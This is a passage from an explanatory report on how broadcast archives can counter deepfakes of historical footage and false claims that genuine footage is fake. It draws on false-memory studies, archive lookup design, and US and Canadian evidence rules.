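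Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, came closer to testing memory itself, because all 200 participants first saw the genuine images. They looked at 24 of them, did an unrelated task and then saw a second set. One group of 50 saw the same images again. The other three groups saw AI-edited images, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited images. The edits added, removed or changed people, objects and surroundings, such as by adding soldiers to a scene.

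Videos of edited images had the strongest effect. People who saw them reported 2.05 times as many false memories as people who saw the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in those false memories. When the edits involved people, 45.3 per cent of the memories this group reported were false.

Participants in this experiment were recalling a picture they had seen shortly before, not an event they had lived through or watched on the news years ago. Some may also have remembered both versions and mixed up which came first. The result is still relevant to the 1989 programme because many viewers know the press conference only from pictures.

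Fake video may be no better than text at creating false memories, however. Gillian Murphy and colleagues (2023) showed 436 people deepfake clips from film remakes that did not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. On average, 49 per cent "remembered" a given remake, but short written descriptions were just as effective at creating false memories. An archive should therefore correct false captions and articles as well as false footage.

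These studies also suggest that the archive should write down what someone who attended the press conference remembers before showing them a disputed clip. If the witness first watches the version without the woman, nobody can tell afterwards whether the memory comes from 1989 or from the clip.

### Helping the public find the original

An archive can offer a public lookup service. A user uploads a clip, and the service computes a content hash, searches the archive's index and returns the programme, date and time of the closest match. The user can then watch the archive's version next to the uploaded one.

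An archive lookup should return more than the seconds that match a clip. When *Panorama* joined two lines from Trump's speech, both were genuine, so a lookup would have found each of them. Only the full speech shows how far apart they were. An archive may be unable to publish a whole programme because of music rights, agency footage or privacy, but it can often clear the rights to a few minutes around a disputed passage.

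A forger could upload one version of a fake after another until the lookup service no longer finds the original, so the archive should restrict repeated searches. It should also leave confidential recordings out of the public index.

Newsrooms need an answer while the fake is still spreading. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that false memories resist correction because people sincerely believe them. The archive can prepare by publishing a contact address that someone monitors at weekends, and by letting the archivist on duty release a short excerpt without the director's approval. When the archive shows the fake, it should use a still with a label across the picture, because an unlabelled copy on its website could circulate with the archive's name attached.

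Even a good answer may not reach the people who saw the fake. Makhortykh (2026) observes in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that more high-quality information about the Holocaust is available than ever, but is hard to get to audiences. The memorials therefore want platforms to act before users complain and to stop paying accounts that spread distortions. They also offer to help improve the platforms' detection systems.

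### When the search finds nothing

A failed search can mean that someone fabricated the clip, but it can also mean that another station broadcast it, the archive has not digitised the tape, or someone cropped the clip too heavily for the software to recognise it.

The more complete an archive's index is, the more strongly a failed search suggests that a clip was invented. Suppose an archive has indexed 60 per cent of a station's 1989 news, and its software recognises 95 per cent of clips from indexed programmes. A search for a genuine clip from that year's news would then find a match 57 per cent of the time and fail 43 per cent of the time. A wholly invented clip almost never matches. If the clip seemed equally likely to be genuine or wholly invented before the search, a failed search raises the chance that it was invented to 1 / (1 + 0.43), or about 70 per cent. With a complete index, that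 chance would be about 95 per cent.

The archive's reply should make this difference clear:

| Search result | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Match, and the pictures agree | "This is from our recording of the evening news. The surrounding minutes are here." |
| Match, but the pictures differ | "Our recording shows a woman who is missing from this clip. Both versions are here." |
| No match, but the archive has the full programme for the claimed date | "This clip is not in that programme. It could come from another date or station." |
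| No match, and the holdings are incomplete | "We have not found this clip. We hold about 60 per cent of that year's news, so we cannot say whether it was broadcast." |

None of these replies means that the event did not happen. To find out whether it did, researchers need other evidence, such as newspapers, police logs and accounts from people who lived nearby. If a clip shows a riot in a city centre in 1989 but no local newspaper mentioned one that week, the lack of coverage is much stronger evidence against the riot than a gap in one archive.

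The same limit applies to a new German project, the Global Authentic Memory Initiative. The federal government is contributing €100,000 and Google's charity, Google.org, is contributing €300,000, according to Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*. Archives and memorials will be able to give each digitised item a digital fingerprint, a time-stamp and their own signature. The Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials took part in the first pilots. The system should make it easier to defend genuine photographs in these collections. But a missing entry won't show that a photograph is invented, because genuine photographs that no archive has seen, such as those in family albums, won't have entries either.

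### When someone calls the genuine clip a fake

Now suppose that the woman in the 1989 clip is running for office. She has always denied attending the press conference, and says that AI put her in the picture. The archive should first ask what she thinks happened, because different evidence answers different accusations:

| Accusation | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Someone used a 2026 AI tool on the master | A hash of the same file, published in 2019 |
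| Someone altered the digital file earlier | The broadcast tape |
| The archive falsified both file and tape | A viewer's VHS recording, or a copy that a foreign partner has held since before the dispute |
| The station altered the picture before broadcast | The unedited camera tape, or another photographer's negatives |
| The clip comes from a different event | The station's log, the script and press reports |

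The archive should also explain any AI label on copies of the clip, since someone may have added it in a reversal attack. If the archive has only an undocumented file from 2009, it should say so, because the woman's denial could be true.

Courts and voters may react differently to an unsupported denial. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments on voters' reactions, with more than 15,000 American adults. The title refers to the benefit liars gain when people know convincing fakes exist. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by hypothetical responses from the politicians. When the report was in writing, calling it misinformation raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. The same denials had little effect when participants saw video of the scandal.

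This is encouraging for archives, but the researchers collected their data before realistic AI video was common. Viewers who now see fakes every week may be more likely to believe a claim that footage is a deepfake. The experiments also measured immediate reactions, not what people believed after weeks of argument.

### What US courts accept

Federal courts in the United States usually require little proof that evidence is authentic. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. Testimony from someone who knows the recording is often sufficient.

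Two provisions in force since 2017 let a qualified person's written certificate replace testimony about technical matters:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic system generated, if the system produces accurate results. An archive could use it for the log of its fixity checks.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification confirms the copy. A technician could certify that the court's copy of the 1989 master has the same SHA-256 hash as the archive's file.

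In both cases, the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. The certificates save time and travel but do not prove that the master matches the 1989 broadcast. Rule 901 also allows documents and data to be authenticated if they are at least 20 years old, look unsuspicious and came from a place where one would expect to find them. A court that accepts a videotape under this provision would have another reason to admit the programme.

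Rulemakers have drafted a stricter test for suspected deepfakes, called Rule 901(c). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published a working version in May. It has two steps:

1. The person who calls an item fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated all or part of it with generative AI. Merely saying "deepfake" is not enough.
2. If they succeed, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

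The woman in our example could not trigger the second step just by denying she was there. If she did trigger it, testimony from the retired camera operator would not ordinarily be enough, because the committee thinks even a knowledgeable witness can mistake a deepfake for real footage. The archive's old hashes and outside copies would matter much more than they do under the current rule.

Old footage could be at a disadvantage in the first step, though. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that might support a challenge, including inconsistent time-stamps, compression artefacts, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Many genuine copies of a 1989 programme would have all four. For example, the file might be dated 20 years after the broadcast, the original might be a tape, and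 there might be no record of who kept it in the 1990s. If an archive documents the ordinary causes of these flaws, a challenger will find it harder to present the flaws as signs of fabrication.

The draft also applies only to generative AI. If the woman claimed that an effects artist had painted her into the picture in 1995, the ordinary low standard would still apply.

### Why the proposed US rules have stalled

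Neither this draft nor a related one, Rule 707, is in force. Rule 707 concerns evidence that is acknowledged to be AI output. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that the method is reliable if a court would treat the same evidence from a person as expert testimony. The revised version normally requires an expert to explain the system. It would probably cover a deepfake detector's result for the 1989 clip, but not a simple comparison of SHA-256 hashes, which produces no prediction or recommendation.

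Proskauer reports that in June 2026 the committee's parent body sent Rule 707 back for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

One reason for waiting is that few cases have reached the courts. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 (1.6 per cent) said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings. They led to an indictment, which prosecutors later dropped. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. The rulemakers learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

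At the committee's October meeting, experts from OpenAI and Meta argued that the problem will grow. Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Companies that sell generative tools have an interest in how courts see them, but these warnings do not make their products look good. In Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three legal scholars point out that the rules leave authenticity to judges and juries, and so assume that they can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least notice when they cannot.

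US judges already have some power over baseless claims that evidence is fake. They can exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake evidence if nothing connects it to the evidence in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won at trial, but the court later reversed the judgment.

### Canada's approach

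*Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes in court and more accusations that real evidence is fake. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, Canada has no separate law on AI evidence, so the Canada Evidence Act applies. The Act's threshold resembles the American one. The Act also lets a court presume that an electronic record is sound if someone outside the dispute stored it in the ordinary course of business, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This could help a litigant who relies on an independent archive.

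*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's non-binding guidance for judges from a lawyer's point of view. The Council advises judges neither to accept nor to dismiss a claim of fakery merely because deepfakes exist. The person making the claim should point to something specific, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a motive to fabricate. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that the technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police camera footage had been manipulated.

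The Council also distinguishes challenges to the file from challenges to what it shows, and notes that storage logs can address only the first. Judges should ask who vouches for a recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" has shown only that they have a copy. An archive should therefore send someone who can explain how the tape arrived and how staff digitised it, not just the employee who downloaded the clip.

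The Council considers commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to decide whether high-quality video is real. A party that relies on one should have an expert explain its method and error rates. Ontario may go further than this guidance, since a subcommittee there is exploring new civil rules for challenging suspected AI evidence, according to the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*.

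### Should archives put more footage online?

Public access helps people check both fake footage and claims that real footage is fake. If the full 1989 programme is online, a journalist can find the woman in minutes, without relying on the archive to answer. People who downloaded the programme can also expose a later change by the archive itself, much as viewers preserved programmes that RTHK deleted.

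But forgers can take faces, voices, studio sets and authentic-looking tape noise from the same footage. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the US federal judiciary has cited deepfakes as a reason to keep cameras out of its courtrooms. Late-night hosts may be easy to imitate partly because so much similar footage of them is available.

The harm from putting another recording online depends on who is in it. A forger imitating a former prime minister can find hours of video elsewhere, so closing one archive would hardly slow them down, and the public would lose a way to check the forgery. For a private person who gave a single interview in 1989, the archive may have the only recording of their voice. Keeping that interview offline protects them, although a forger could still animate their face from a photograph.

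For most news broadcasts, the benefit of checking probably outweighs the extra risk. For interviews with private people, archives can publish only the hash and a description, and let researchers watch the recording on the premises. If a fake version of such an interview spreads, the archive can ask the person or their family for permission to release the few seconds that refute it.
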